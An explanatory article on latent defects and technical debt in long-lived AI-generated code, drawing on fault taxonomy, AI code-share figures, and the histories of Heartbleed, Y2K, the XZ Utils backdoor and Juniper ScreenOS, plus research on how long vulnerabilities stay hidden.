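# Latent defects and technical debt in long-lived AI-generated code

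## What are latent defects and technical debt?

A latent defect is a fault in software already accepted and in use that has not yet caused a failure anyone has noticed. Technical debt consists of choices in the code that saved effort at the time but make later changes slower, riskier or more expensive. Both problems are as old as programming, but they matter more now because language models, AI systems that generate text, also write program code, including most of the new code at some large companies.

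Nearly all of that AI-written code is less than two years old. Researchers can observe the flaws it has initially and in its first months, but they have to infer what it will cost in its fifth or tenth year, mostly from the history of human-written software.

### Fault, trigger and failure

People use "bug" to mean a mistake in the code, the moment the program goes wrong, or the problem a customer complains about. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause, such as a wrong line of code. An error is the wrong state that the fault produces inside the running system, such as a wrong value in memory. A failure is the event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. A fault is active when it is producing an error and dormant otherwise. The input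 that makes a dormant fault active is its activation pattern, or trigger.

Suppose a small online shop labels its orders ORD-00001, ORD-00002 and so on. A programmer, or a language model, writes this function in the programming language Python to produce the next label:

```python
def next_order(labels):
    latest = max(labels, default="ORD-00000")
    number = int(latest[4:]) + 1
    return "ORD-" + str(number).zfill(5)
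```

The function takes the labels of all orders so far, picks the highest, adds one to its number and pads the result with zeros to five digits. The author tries it with no orders, one, 417 and 12,000, and it returns the right answer each time.

The fault is in the line that picks the highest label. Labels are text, and Python compares text character by character, which matches numerical order when the labels are the same length. The shop's 100,000th order correctly gets the label ORD-100000. For the next order, the function compares ORD-100000 with ORD-99999, ranks the 9 above the 1, and picks ORD-99999 as the highest. It then assigns ORD-100000 again, and does the same for every order after that. At 50 orders a day, the duplicates start after about five and a half years.

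Here the trigger is a list that contains a six-digit label, and the error is the wrong value in `latest`. The rest of the system determines when the failure comes and what form it takes. Avižienis and colleagues point out that an error may never become a failure, because redundancy blocks it or nothing ever uses the wrong value. If the shop's database refuses duplicate labels, the shop stops taking orders within the minute. If the database accepts them and the warehouse also checks customers' names, the duplicates may go unnoticed for weeks before a parcel goes to the wrong house.

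The code that fails is the same code the author tested, and the only change is that the shop has grown. Somebody assumed, probably without thinking about it, that the shop would never take more than 99,999 orders, and for years that was true. The assumption may not have been the programmer's. Under the 2004 definitions, a service can also fail because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. If the owner asked for "five-digit labels", the limit was already in the request.

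The fault in this example is easier to reproduce than most real ones, since anyone can trigger it by giving the function a six-digit label. Avižienis and colleagues call such faults solid. They write that most of the faults that remain in large, complex programs are elusive, meaning that the trigger is a rare combination of the program's internal state and incoming requests, or a heavy load that upsets the timing. A programmer who has seen an elusive fault once may not be able to reproduce it.

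A defect can also stay dormant for only a short time. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, replaced a number in a test script with a named constant but never defined the constant. Python looks up a name only when it runs the line that uses it, so the error appeared only when the script reached that line. The faulty line stayed in the project for over three weeks before a maintainer added the missing definition.

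A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can use to make software do what it should not. The shop triggers the order-label defect through ordinary trading, when it reaches its 100,000th order, but an attacker who knows of a vulnerability can send the rare input on purpose. A long record without failures is therefore poor evidence that the code is safe.

### Principal and interest

The term "technical debt" compares a shortcut in code to a loan. Suppose a programmer can build a feature properly in 8 hours, or take a shortcut and finish in 3. The 5 hours saved are the principal. The interest is the extra time needed for each later change to that part of the program, say 1 hour a month in total. After five months, the interest equals the time saved. After three years, it has reached 36 hours, and the principal is still outstanding, because doing the job properly takes another 5 hours, or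 more if other people have built on the shortcut.

Taking on debt can be sensible. If the feature is a holiday sale page that the shop will delete after three months, the shortcut saves 5 hours now and adds 3 hours of work later. But usually nobody knows how long the code will stay in use. The interest is also hard to see, because tangled code adds work only when somebody has to change it, and then it looks like a task that took longer than expected.

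A defect makes the program do the wrong thing under some condition. Code with a lot of technical debt may do the right thing under every condition and still be hard to maintain. A rough way to tell them apart is whether the fix changes what the program does. Repairing a defect does, while removing debt only makes the code easier to change later.

Technical debt and latent defects can each turn into the other. Suppose the shop also wants labels for invoices and returned goods, and the programmer copies the order function twice instead of writing one function for all three uses. The copies work, so this is debt. Later someone notices the comparison fault and repairs it in the order and invoice versions, but does not know about the returns version. The debt has helped to preserve a latent defect in the returns system. It is just as common for a defect to turn into debt. After the duplicate labels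 appear, a hurried developer leaves the function alone and adds a nightly script that renames the duplicates. Customers stop complaining, but every later change to the order system has to allow for the script.

A second example from Liu and colleagues is close to the boundary between a latent defect and technical debt. In the open-source project hysteria2, Copilot wrote a command and set it to run through the system shell, the program that interprets typed commands. This creates a risk of command injection, in which an attacker adds their own commands through user text that becomes part of the shell command. In the lines that Liu and colleagues reproduce, the command was fixed text, so an attacker could not inject anything. But adding a user-supplied file name, for example, would have been a small and natural edit that created a vulnerability. A developer later removed the shell setting in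 a change that Copilot helped write.

Researchers don't all separate technical debt from defects in the same way. Liu and colleagues use a conventional definition of technical debt, choices that put short-term speed ahead of long-term quality. But their count includes security issues, mistakes that affect what the program does, and code smells, which are patterns that work but tend to make code harder to understand or change. Their totals therefore mix debt in the narrow sense with defects.

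### From a request to a release

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little human direction. People are giving agents longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent. It found that the share of individual users who had given Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year.

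Suppose a developer at the shop asks an agent to add labels for returned goods. The agent searches the project's files, finds `next_order`, writes a similar function and runs the program to test it. It then records the result as a commit, which is a change to the project's code stored with its date, author and a short message. Researchers can use a project's history of commits to find the change that introduced a fault. Commits can also show who or what wrote the code. Liu and colleagues identified AI-written commits by the account names, e-mail addresses and co-author lines that AI tools leave in them. Code that a developer copies from a chat window may have no such mark.

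Next the agent opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can examine before it becomes part of the project. Projects differ in which checks they require at this point, and in what order. Three are common:

- In code review, another person, and increasingly another AI system, reads the changed lines and judges whether they do the job and fit the rest of the program. What a reviewer can catch depends on time, attention and knowledge of the code around the change.
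- Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, which leaves open every input that nobody chose.
- Static analysis checks the code by program without running it, mostly by searching for patterns that are known to cause trouble, and so has little to offer on a mistake that fits no pattern.

Static analysis easily finds mistakes like the librealsense fault, which was an undefined name. It also easily finds duplicate entries, such as the second `lazyConnect` in a list of settings that Liu and colleagues show from a commit by Anthropic's model Claude. The order-label function would probably pass all three checks, because it is short and readable, it gives the right answer for any shop of ordinary size, and taking the maximum of a list is a very common operation.

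If the checks pass and someone approves the change, it is merged into the main version of the code and reaches users with the next release. Some projects move through these steps very fast. Claude made 3,957 commits and added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks in a project Anthropic published to build a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run). Liu and colleagues think it unlikely that people review everything thoroughly at that pace. In ordinary companies, the extra code seems to create a backlog for reviewers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that took up AI tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Reviewers were evidently still objecting to changes, and the backlog had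 become a limit on how much the firms could release.

A fault that gets past every check becomes a latent defect in released software. If it is a vulnerability and someone finds and reports it, it may receive an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Each entry has its own number, so that users of the affected software can tell they are discussing the same flaw. The number includes the year of the catalogue entry, but the commit that introduced the flaw may be much older. Faults that do not affect security do not belong in the catalogue, however much damage they do.

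### How much code AI writes, and who looks after it

The highest figures come from companies that build the models. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Google's engineers approve that code before it enters the codebase. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the production codebase as of May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). The share was in the low single digits before the company launched its agent Claude Code in February 2025.

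The percentage of code written by AI depends a good deal on what one counts. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) notes that Anthropic's leadership puts the company's share above 90% when it includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* raises the same difficulty about scripts that someone runs once and throws away. Merged code is the better measure for latent defects, since a script that runs only once can't fail years later.

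Elsewhere the share is lower and the evidence weaker. Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), which reports the survey, adds that the share across the whole industry remains unmeasured. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports that a 2026 survey by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, put AI-generated code at 47%. About half is a fair guess for developers who answer such surveys. All these figures cover new code, but the programs that companies run today also contain code that people wrote over the preceding decades.

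Code tends to stay in use because other programs and people come to depend on it, and because the expense of replacing something that appears to work is hard to justify. The people who wrote it move to other projects or employers long before it is replaced. Those who inherit it keep modifying it, and Avižienis and colleagues class all such maintenance as a form of development, which can introduce new faults.

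A human author who has moved to another team can still answer questions about the code, but an agent's involvement usually ends with the task. What the agent considered is lost unless it or the developer recorded it in a comment, a test or the commit message. The developer who approved the change may remember it for a while. When the shop's labels begin to repeat five and a half years later, whoever investigates may have only the code, its history and the name of a discontinued model.

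## How did Heartbleed, Y2K and planted backdoors go unnoticed?

Some flaws stay hidden because nobody notices that a check is missing. Others come from an assumption that holds for years and then fails, and a few survive because someone deliberately hid them. The best-documented cases are all in human-written software.

### Heartbleed: a missing comparison

OpenSSL is a free library of encryption code that many web servers use to protect their connections. On 31 December 2011 its developers added support for heartbeats, short messages that let either end of a connection check that the other is still there. The new code lacked one comparison, so anyone who could connect to an affected server could read parts of its memory. More than two years passed before anyone reported the problem.

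*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten et al., 2014) describes the format of a heartbeat request. The request starts with one byte for its type and two bytes for the payload's length, followed by the payload, which can be any data, and at least 16 bytes of random padding. The receiver has to send the payload back unchanged.

Suppose a client sends the payload `BIRD`. The request takes up 23 bytes: 1 for the message type, 2 for the length field, 4 for the payload and 16 for padding. The length field contains the number 4, so the server copies 4 bytes into its reply, starting where the payload begins. If an attacker sends the same 23 bytes but puts 20,000 in the length field, the faulty code copies 20,000 bytes from the same point. The first 4 are `BIRD`, the next 16 are the padding, and the remaining 19,980 are whatever comes next in the program's memory. That could include another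 user's password, or the secret key the server uses to prove its identity. A two-byte field can hold any number up to 65,535, so each request could extract about 64 kilobytes, and an attacker could send as many requests as they liked.

The repair, reproduced in *Attack of the week: OpenSSL Heartbleed* (Green, 2014), compares the stated payload length with the size of the message that arrived. The server discards a request if 1 + 2 + stated payload length + 16 is greater than the number of bytes received. For the legitimate request, the sum is 23 and the server received 23 bytes, so it replies. For the attacker's request, the sum is 20,019, so the server discards it.

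In the previous section's terms, the fault was the missing comparison and the trigger was a request that overstated its length, which ordinary software has no reason to send. The server also kept running normally after an attack, so its operators saw no failure.

The faulty code reached users in OpenSSL 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012. Neel Mehta, who worked on security at Google, found the flaw on 21 March 2014, and Google told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. The next day a Finnish security firm, Codenomicon, found it independently. OpenSSL published the repair on 7 April 2014, 828 days after the faulty change. *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*, Henson's commit containing the repair, credits Mehta with the discovery.

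Durumeric and colleagues estimate that, among the million most popular websites, 24% to 55% of those offering encrypted connections were initially vulnerable to Heartbleed. They found no attacks from before the announcement in traffic recorded at four places, although Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, says a few targeted attacks may have occurred. Attack attempts began less than a day after the announcement. The researchers' own scanner also had a defect. It listed servers as safe by default, so a server whose test timed out stayed on the safe list. They estimate that the scanner's false negative rate was between 6.5% and 10.5%.

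### Why the checks missed it

According to Wheeler, the author of the OpenSSL change was trying to avoid vulnerabilities, and a second person reviewed and accepted the code, but neither realised that the length needed checking. Wheeler says this is because reviewers usually have to judge a new feature and look for security holes at the same time, which makes the holes easier to miss. OpenSSL's code was also very complicated, and only one person was working on it full-time when the flaw came to light.

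Tests were unlikely to catch Heartbleed, because most developers write tests that give a program correct input and check for correct output. Connecting OpenSSL to other companies' software would not have exposed the bug either, since those programs also follow the rules and send true lengths. Some projects measure coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. But coverage tools only identify existing code that no test has run, so a test suite with 100% coverage could still have missed Heartbleed, which was caused by a missing comparison.

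Fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs, produces the malformed messages that ordinary tests leave out, but most fuzzers of the time looked only for crashes. Writing past the end of a buffer (a block of memory set aside for data) often crashes a program, but reading past the end usually does not. A fuzzer could have sent the request that triggered Heartbleed, received 64 kilobytes of secrets in reply and recorded nothing unusual. Some fuzzers would not have sent that request at all. The Sulley toolkit, for example, filled in correct lengths unless users changed a setting.

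Commercial static analysers did no better, although they looked for this general type of error. Synopsys' *detecting heartbleed with static analysis* reports that its free scanning service had found other defects in OpenSSL but not Heartbleed. A developer at GrammaTech, a rival company, ran its analyser, CodeSonar, on the code as soon as the news broke and found nothing. GrammaTech's *finding heartbleed with codesonar* attributes this to the long and indirect route by which data reached the faulty lines. Wheeler adds that CodeSonar could in principle have followed data all the way from the network, but that this was too slow for normal use. CodeSonar did find the flaw when GrammaTech turned on this tracking for the right part of the code. Wheeler gives the company no credit for that, because it already knew where the flaw was.

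The one reported exception was CQual++, a free research tool. Someone at an unnamed government laboratory said it had found Heartbleed where the commercial tools had not. They also said it was difficult to run and interpret, which may be why nobody had used it on OpenSSL in time. This report is second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than the vendors' admissions about their own products.

### What would have caught it

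Wheeler lists methods that would have caught Heartbleed, ordered roughly from least effort to most. The first is negative testing, in which the developer sends input that the program should reject. For a number field, that means at least trying values that are too small, too large, zero and negative. These tests would have exposed Heartbleed at once, because the specification already required the receiver to discard a heartbeat request with an excessive length. Reviewers would probably have caught it too if they had accepted no change until its author showed that the code checks every field that comes from outside.

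Fuzzing could have found Heartbleed if testers had combined it with better error detection. AddressSanitizer, a compiler option first released in 2012, stops a program when it reads outside a buffer. Christopher Celi of the US standards institute NIST confirmed that it catches a request that exploits Heartbleed on a vulnerable version of OpenSSL. In 2015 Hanno Boeck used a fuzzer, american fuzzy lop, to generate the requests. Combined with AddressSanitizer, the fuzzer found Heartbleed in six hours on ordinary hardware. But Boeck thought that the fuzzer was probably not good enough to do this easily in early 2014, when few people had heard of it.

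The options that take more work include writing the library in another language. OpenSSL is written in C, which, unlike most other languages, lets a program read past the end of a buffer. Formal proof, a computer-checked demonstration that a program meets a written specification, would also have exposed the flaw. The C standard does not define what happens when a program reads out of bounds, so an attempt to prove almost anything about the heartbeat code would have failed at that read.

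The right test is easier to name after a bug is found. A programmer who doesn't think to check a length may not think to test it either. Wheeler answers that different people can write the negative tests, working through the specification field by field without knowing where the mistakes are. That seems right for Heartbleed, where a public specification stated the rule, but many programs have no such specification.

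The two groups that found the flaw both went outside the usual routine. Mehta was reading the existing source code for security problems. Codenomicon's engineers had extended their fuzzer to examine replies as well as crashes. The fuzzer raised a warning when a small request produced a very large reply, and then an alarm over the reply's contents.

### Y2K: an assumption with an expiry date

The order-label function in the previous section worked until the shop needed a sixth digit. The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was the same kind of fault in a large part of the world's software. From the early decades of business computing, programmers commonly stored a year as two digits, so 67 stood for 1967. Storage was expensive, and the punched cards that held much of businesses' data had only 80 columns each. Leaving out the "19" saved two columns per date.

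Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told a Senate committee in 1998 that he had written programs with two-digit years in the 1960s and 1970s and had been proud of the space he saved. It had not occurred to him that they would last more than a few years. Two digits were a sensible choice for programs expected to be in use so briefly. The trouble arose because people kept the programs running and used the same date format in new systems so that old and new could exchange data.

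Suppose a program calculates people's ages by subtracting the last two digits of their birth year from those of the current year. For somebody born in 1967, this gives 99 − 67 = 32 in 1999, which is correct, but 00 − 67 = −67 in 2000. If the program rejects negative ages, it stops and somebody investigates. If it ignores the minus sign, it gets 67 instead of 33, and because 67 is a believable age, the error can go on to affect a pension or an insurance premium.

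At the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, a computer estimated the risk of Down's syndrome in pregnancy partly from the mother's age. After the new year in 2000 it began to get ages wrong, but it kept working and its output looked normal. Nobody corrected the error until May. *The Guardian* reported in September 2001 that 154 women had received incorrect results.

The cost of Y2K repairs is uncertain. In the 1990s Gartner, a research and consulting firm, forecast worldwide spending of $300 billion to $600 billion. The US Department of Commerce, in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (1999), put American spending at about $100 billion from 1995 to 2001. Neither figure is an audited total. Many organisations also took the chance to replace old systems, so some of the money bought equipment they would have needed anyway.

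### Windowing, 2020 and 2038

The thorough repair was to store all four digits, but this meant changing every file, form and program that used the date. Many organisations chose a cheaper method called windowing, in which the data keeps its two digits and the program sets the century using a cut-off. With a cut-off of 20, for example, it reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. The age calculation then correctly gives 2000 − 1967 = 33.

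On 1 January 2020, that program reads the current year as 1920 and calculates the same person's age as −47. Windowing repaired one latent defect but introduced another that would take effect later. In the previous section's terms, it was also technical debt, which was reasonable if the owner replaced the program within twenty years.

In late 2019, Splunk, which makes software for searching computer logs, warned its customers that older versions would stop recognising two-digit years on 1 January 2020, because they accepted such years only up to 19. New York's parking meters stopped taking cards on the same day. In *New Scientist* that month, Stokel-Walker attributed the meter failure and several others to windowing. The city said a supplier had not extended an end date in the payment software, which may have been a separate mistake.

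The next date of this kind is 19 January 2038. Many systems store time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Those that use a signed 32-bit number will reach its maximum value, 2,147,483,647, at 03:14:07 Universal Time that day. A second later the number typically wraps round to −2,147,483,648, which represents a date in December 1901. A 64-bit number removes the limit for all practical purposes, and most new systems use one, but 32-bit times remain in old file formats, in databases and in small devices that nobody updates. Programs that work with future dates run into the problem early. One that calculates the final payment on a 30-year mortgage has needed dates after January 2038 since 2008. Code added to a project at the end of 2026, whether by a person or a model, only has to stay in use for a little over eleven years to reach the 2038 date itself.

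### Was the Y2K repair effort needed?

Very little went badly wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from that. The economist Quiggin (2005) argued in *The Y2K scare* that much of the spending on Y2K preparation was unnecessary. Countries that had prepared late or lightly came through about as well as those that spent heavily, and so did small businesses and schools that had done almost nothing. If unrepaired systems had been as dangerous as people feared, some of these countries and organizations should have had serious trouble.

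Martyn Thomas, a software engineer, had worked on Y2K repairs for the accounting firm Deloitte. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, a 2017 lecture at Gresham College in London, he argued that engineers had found and corrected many serious faults before 2000, and that their success made the danger look imaginary afterwards. Countries that did little to prepare were also not a fair comparison, because they often depended less on old custom-written software and benefited when foreign manufacturers repaired the products they used.

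Settling this would have required leaving a random set of banks and power companies unrepaired, which nobody did. Quiggin's comparison is decent evidence against the late effort to check almost every device that contained a chip. It is much weaker evidence about the central systems of banks, insurers and governments, which constantly calculated with dates and where anyone could demonstrate the fault by setting the clock forward. Sheffield shows what an unrepaired calculation could do. The repairs to those central systems were probably necessary, but a good part of the remaining expense probably was not.

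### XZ Utils: a backdoor in two parts

A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that someone put there on purpose. Its author can write the code to pass review and tests.

XZ Utils is a set of free programs for compressing files, and many Linux systems use its library, liblzma. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained the project for years. Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, used e-mails and commits to reconstruct how somebody using the name Jia Tan gained control of it. Jia Tan sent a first, harmless change on 29 October 2021, and other good ones followed. From April 2022, two more accounts, named Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, complained on the mailing list about slow progress and called for a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. Cox thinks somebody probably invented the two complainers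 to pressure Collin.

By 30 December 2022, Jia Tan could add changes without Collin's approval, and in March 2023 they published their first release. Two days later, they changed the settings of a Google service that fuzzes open-source projects so that they would receive its bug reports on XZ. In July, they switched off a feature that the backdoor later used, but only for the fuzzing service. Cox notes that this step could have been innocent, as could most of the others when considered individually.

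The backdoor had two parts. On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added the first, a set of binary files, to the project's test data. A compression library needs test files like these, including deliberately damaged ones, and reviewers cannot read them as they would read code. The second part was in a build script, which helps control how source code becomes a working program. Jia Tan put the altered script in the release archive, the packaged copy that Linux distributions download, but not in the public repository where people follow changes. Release archives often contain additional build scripts, so this one did not look suspicious.

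When a distribution built its package from version 5.6.0, the script extracted hidden commands from one test file. Those commands extracted the backdoor from a second test file and built it into liblzma. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, found that this happened only when building a distribution's package on one common type of Linux machine. A developer who compiled the code from the repository got a library without the backdoor. The project's tests would not have revealed anything, since none used the new files in that version.

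The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to machines remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma itself. But Debian and several other distributions had modified OpenSSH to work with systemd, which manages the services on a Linux machine, and systemd's library loaded liblzma. The backdoor got into OpenSSH this way and replaced a function that checks cryptographic keys. An attacker with the right secret could then run commands on the machine without logging in.

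Andres Freund, a developer who wrote that he was not a security researcher, noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian were using a lot of processing time. A failed login took 0.807 seconds instead of 0.299. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. The delay came mostly from the backdoor, which searched through tables of function names each time the login program started. Freund at first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package, but he traced the cause to XZ itself. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the first malicious release. By then, the affected versions had mostly reached pre-release systems.

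The xz backdoor had caused Valgrind errors on Red Hat's systems by 4 March, before Andres Freund discovered it. Jia Tan, who had planted the backdoor, was also the maintainer responsible for explaining the errors. He published a false fix on 8 March and altered the hidden files the next day to stop the errors. The backdoor still slowed logins by half a second, which Freund noticed because he happened to be measuring performance carefully.

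### Juniper ScreenOS: three years in released products

XZ was a near miss, but the backdoor in Juniper Networks' firewalls went out in official releases for more than three years. The firewalls, sold under the name NetScreen, protected company networks and ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted connections over the public internet. To make encryption keys, their operating system, ScreenOS, needed random numbers that nobody else could predict.

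In October 2008 Juniper released a version of its ScreenOS operating system that used Dual EC, a random number generator designed by the US National Security Agency. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) explains the generator's weakness. Its state is a secret number s, and it uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. The output is the first coordinate of sQ, and the next state is the first coordinate of sP.

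Suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. They can recover the point sQ from the output, apart from a sign that makes no difference. Multiplying it by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, whose first coordinate is the next state, so they can predict everything the generator produces afterward. ScreenOS sent out 30 of the output's 32 bytes at the start of a VPN connection, so an attacker had to try at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 values for the other two, which a computer can do quickly. As far as anyone has publicly shown, the generator is safe against an attacker who doesn't know d.

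Juniper said in 2013 that its customers were not at risk, because ScreenOS passed the output of Dual EC through a second generator, X9.31, before using it. The code was supposed to do that. In simplified form it looked like this:

```text
index = 0
reseed()              # calls Dual EC, and also sets index to 32
while index <= 31:
    replace 8 bytes of output with X9.31 output
    index = index + 8
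```

Both routines shared the variable `index`. It was already 32 when the program reached the loop, so the loop never ran and the program sent out the raw Dual EC output. Checkoway and colleagues report that several experienced researchers missed this until Willem Pinckaers pointed it out, even though they knew the routine probably contained a bug. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS for government use had missed it too. As far as Checkoway and colleagues know, Juniper's own engineers wrote this code, and the bug may have been an honest mistake.

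At some point before August 2012, the intruders changed the value of Q in Juniper's source code, presumably to one for which they knew d. They also changed the expected answer in a built-in self-test, so the test still passed. Measuring the output could not have revealed the switch, because the numbers looked as random as before to anyone without d.

They, or someone else, later added a master password for administrators. The security company Rapid7 (2015) found the password, `<<< %s(un='%s') = %u`, in the program's text. It resembles a template for debugging messages, and the code was full of those. The sources disagree about when it was added. Checkoway and colleagues date the first affected release to April 2013 and Rapid7 dates it to late 2013, while Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) says the intruders added the password in 2014. All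 three date the altered Q to 2012.

Juniper had several chances to notice. According to Bloomberg, which relied on an internal document and two people involved in the investigation, the company detected break-ins in 2012 and 2014 but took them for separate attempts to steal trade secrets. The same sources blamed a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. In 2013, after press reports about the National Security Agency had made Dual EC notorious, Juniper assured customers that ScreenOS used a Q the company had made itself, but by then it was shipping the intruders' Q. Comparing the Q in the current code with the one from 2008 would have exposed the change.

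*Important Announcement about ScreenOS* (Worrall, 2015) disclosed both backdoors on 17 December 2015 and said that Juniper had discovered unauthorised code during an internal review. The company has not explained what prompted the review. Outsiders worked quickly once they knew there was something to find. Rapid7 located the password by comparing a patched version with an unpatched one, and an employee of the security firm Fox-IT said that finding it had taken six hours. Juniper's first patch restored its old Q but left in place Dual EC and the loop that never ran. The company committed to removing Dual EC only after the press covered the outside analysis.

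### What finally exposed each flaw

| Flaw | Reached users | Exposed | By what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | March 2012 | April 2014 | A security audit of the source code, and separately a fuzzer that examined replies |
| Two-digit years | From the early decades of business computing | Publicly known long before 2000 | Thinking about the calendar, then a search of each program |
| XZ Utils backdoor | February 2024 | March 2024 | Slow logins and memory errors |
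| ScreenOS altered constant | August 2012 | December 2015 | An internal code review |

Y2K was the easiest of the three to foresee. Anyone who knew about two-digit years could work out when they would fail without reading any programs, and the computer scientist Bob Bemer had warned about them in print by 1971. The hard part was finding every place that used them. There was no such warning of Heartbleed. To find it, someone had to read the relevant lines while looking for that kind of mistake, or build a tool to detect it. Ordinary carelessness was enough to cause the mistake, so there is no reason to expect model-written code to be immune to it.

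The ScreenOS backdoor probably went unnoticed for longer than the XZ backdoor largely because it had fewer side effects. The XZ backdoor had to insert a whole program into a library and locate what it needed in memory, which took time and caused errors. ScreenOS already had a weak design, so the intruders only had to replace a number. The altered firewalls ran as fast as before and passed the same tests, so the main way to find the change was to compare the code itself. A backdoor that is better made than either may still be in use, and famous cases like these are a poor guide to how long an ordinary defect lasts.

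## How long do defects usually stay hidden?

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) found that vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects stayed in the code for about four years on average. The average for OpenSSL was about seven years, though Heartbleed was in its code for only a little over two.

### Tracing a fix back to its origin

A defect's lifetime runs from the commit that introduced it to the commit that fixed it. The fix is usually easy to find, but nobody records when a defect is introduced, so researchers work backwards from the fix. Git's `git blame` command shows which commit last changed each line of a file. If a fix deletes or alters a line, researchers suspect that the commit that last changed that line before the fix introduced the defect. Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published this method in 2005, and it is called SZZ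 after their initials.

In the shop example, the fix would replace the line that picks the highest label, and `git blame` would lead to the commit that added it. But if somebody had renamed the variable `labels` a year before the fix, the trace would stop at the renaming, which didn't cause the defect, and the defect would seem to have lasted one year instead of five and a half.

When the defect is a missing check, the fix may only add lines, which leaves no deleted line to trace (Risse and Böhme, 2026, *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*). *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much such problems matter, using the Linux kernel because its developers label many fixes with a "Fixes:" tag that names the commit at fault. On 76,046 labelled pairs of fixes and faulty commits, six versions of SZZ scored between 0.40 and 0.60 for both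 precision and recall. Roughly half of the commits they identified were the right ones, and they missed about half of the right ones.

About 17% of the fixes could not be traced by any version, and over 13% of the faulty commits shared no files with the fix. In one case, a developer changed a constant that several files used and forgot to convert the units in one of them. The fix was in that file, which the faulty commit had not changed.

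Language models are making this tracing more accurate. Risse and Böhme gave an AI agent the fix and the history of the files the fix changed, and let it search for the commit that introduced the defect. On kernel data, this raised the F1 score from 0.64 to 0.81. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

Alexopoulos and colleagues worked before such agents existed, but they needed only a good estimate of the average date, not the exact commit. They traced the changed lines and the lines on either side of added code, then averaged the dates of all the suspect commits, weighting each date by how many traced lines led to that commit. If three lines lead to a commit from January 2015 and one line leads to a commit from January 2019, the estimate is January 2016.

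They tested this on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origin was already known. The estimates were too long by 117 days on average, with a standard deviation of 932 days. An estimate for a single vulnerability can therefore be off by years, but many of the errors cancel out in a large group. They put the margin of error for an average over 100 vulnerabilities at about 176 days either way.

### Four years on average

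The study covered 5,914 vulnerabilities with CVE entries, all in projects written mainly in C or C++. The averages differ a great deal between projects:

| Project | Average lifetime (years) | Median lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium (web browser) | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Firefox (web browser) | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| OpenSSL | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Tcpdump (network monitor) | 8.7 | 8.9 |
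| All vulnerabilities | 4.1 | 3.0 |

The lifetimes approximately follow an exponential distribution, the same pattern as radioactive decay. If discovery works this way, a ten-year-old vulnerability is just as likely to be found in the next year as one introduced yesterday. The fit is good up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98% of the data.

Alexopoulos and colleagues looked at Linux, Chromium and Firefox separately and found that the apparent differences in how long each type of mistake stayed hidden disappeared. The differences had shown up in the pooled data because projects where defects lasted longer happened to have more of certain types. For example, coding slips such as infinite loops and division by zero had the longest average lifetime overall but the shortest in Firefox.

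The age of the code mattered more. The average lifetime of the vulnerabilities fixed in a given year rose by about 43 days per year, and it moved with the average age of the code in the four projects where the researchers checked this. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it more likely that new vulnerabilities keep arriving about as fast as developers fix them, or faster, than that developers now add few and are working through the old ones. If developers were adding few, young vulnerabilities should have become a smaller share of those fixed, which would have changed the shape of the distribution of lifetimes, but it stayed exponential as the average rose. However, vulnerabilities were younger on average than the code around them, and in Chromium the gap was growing, which may mean that some of the oldest code has few left to find.

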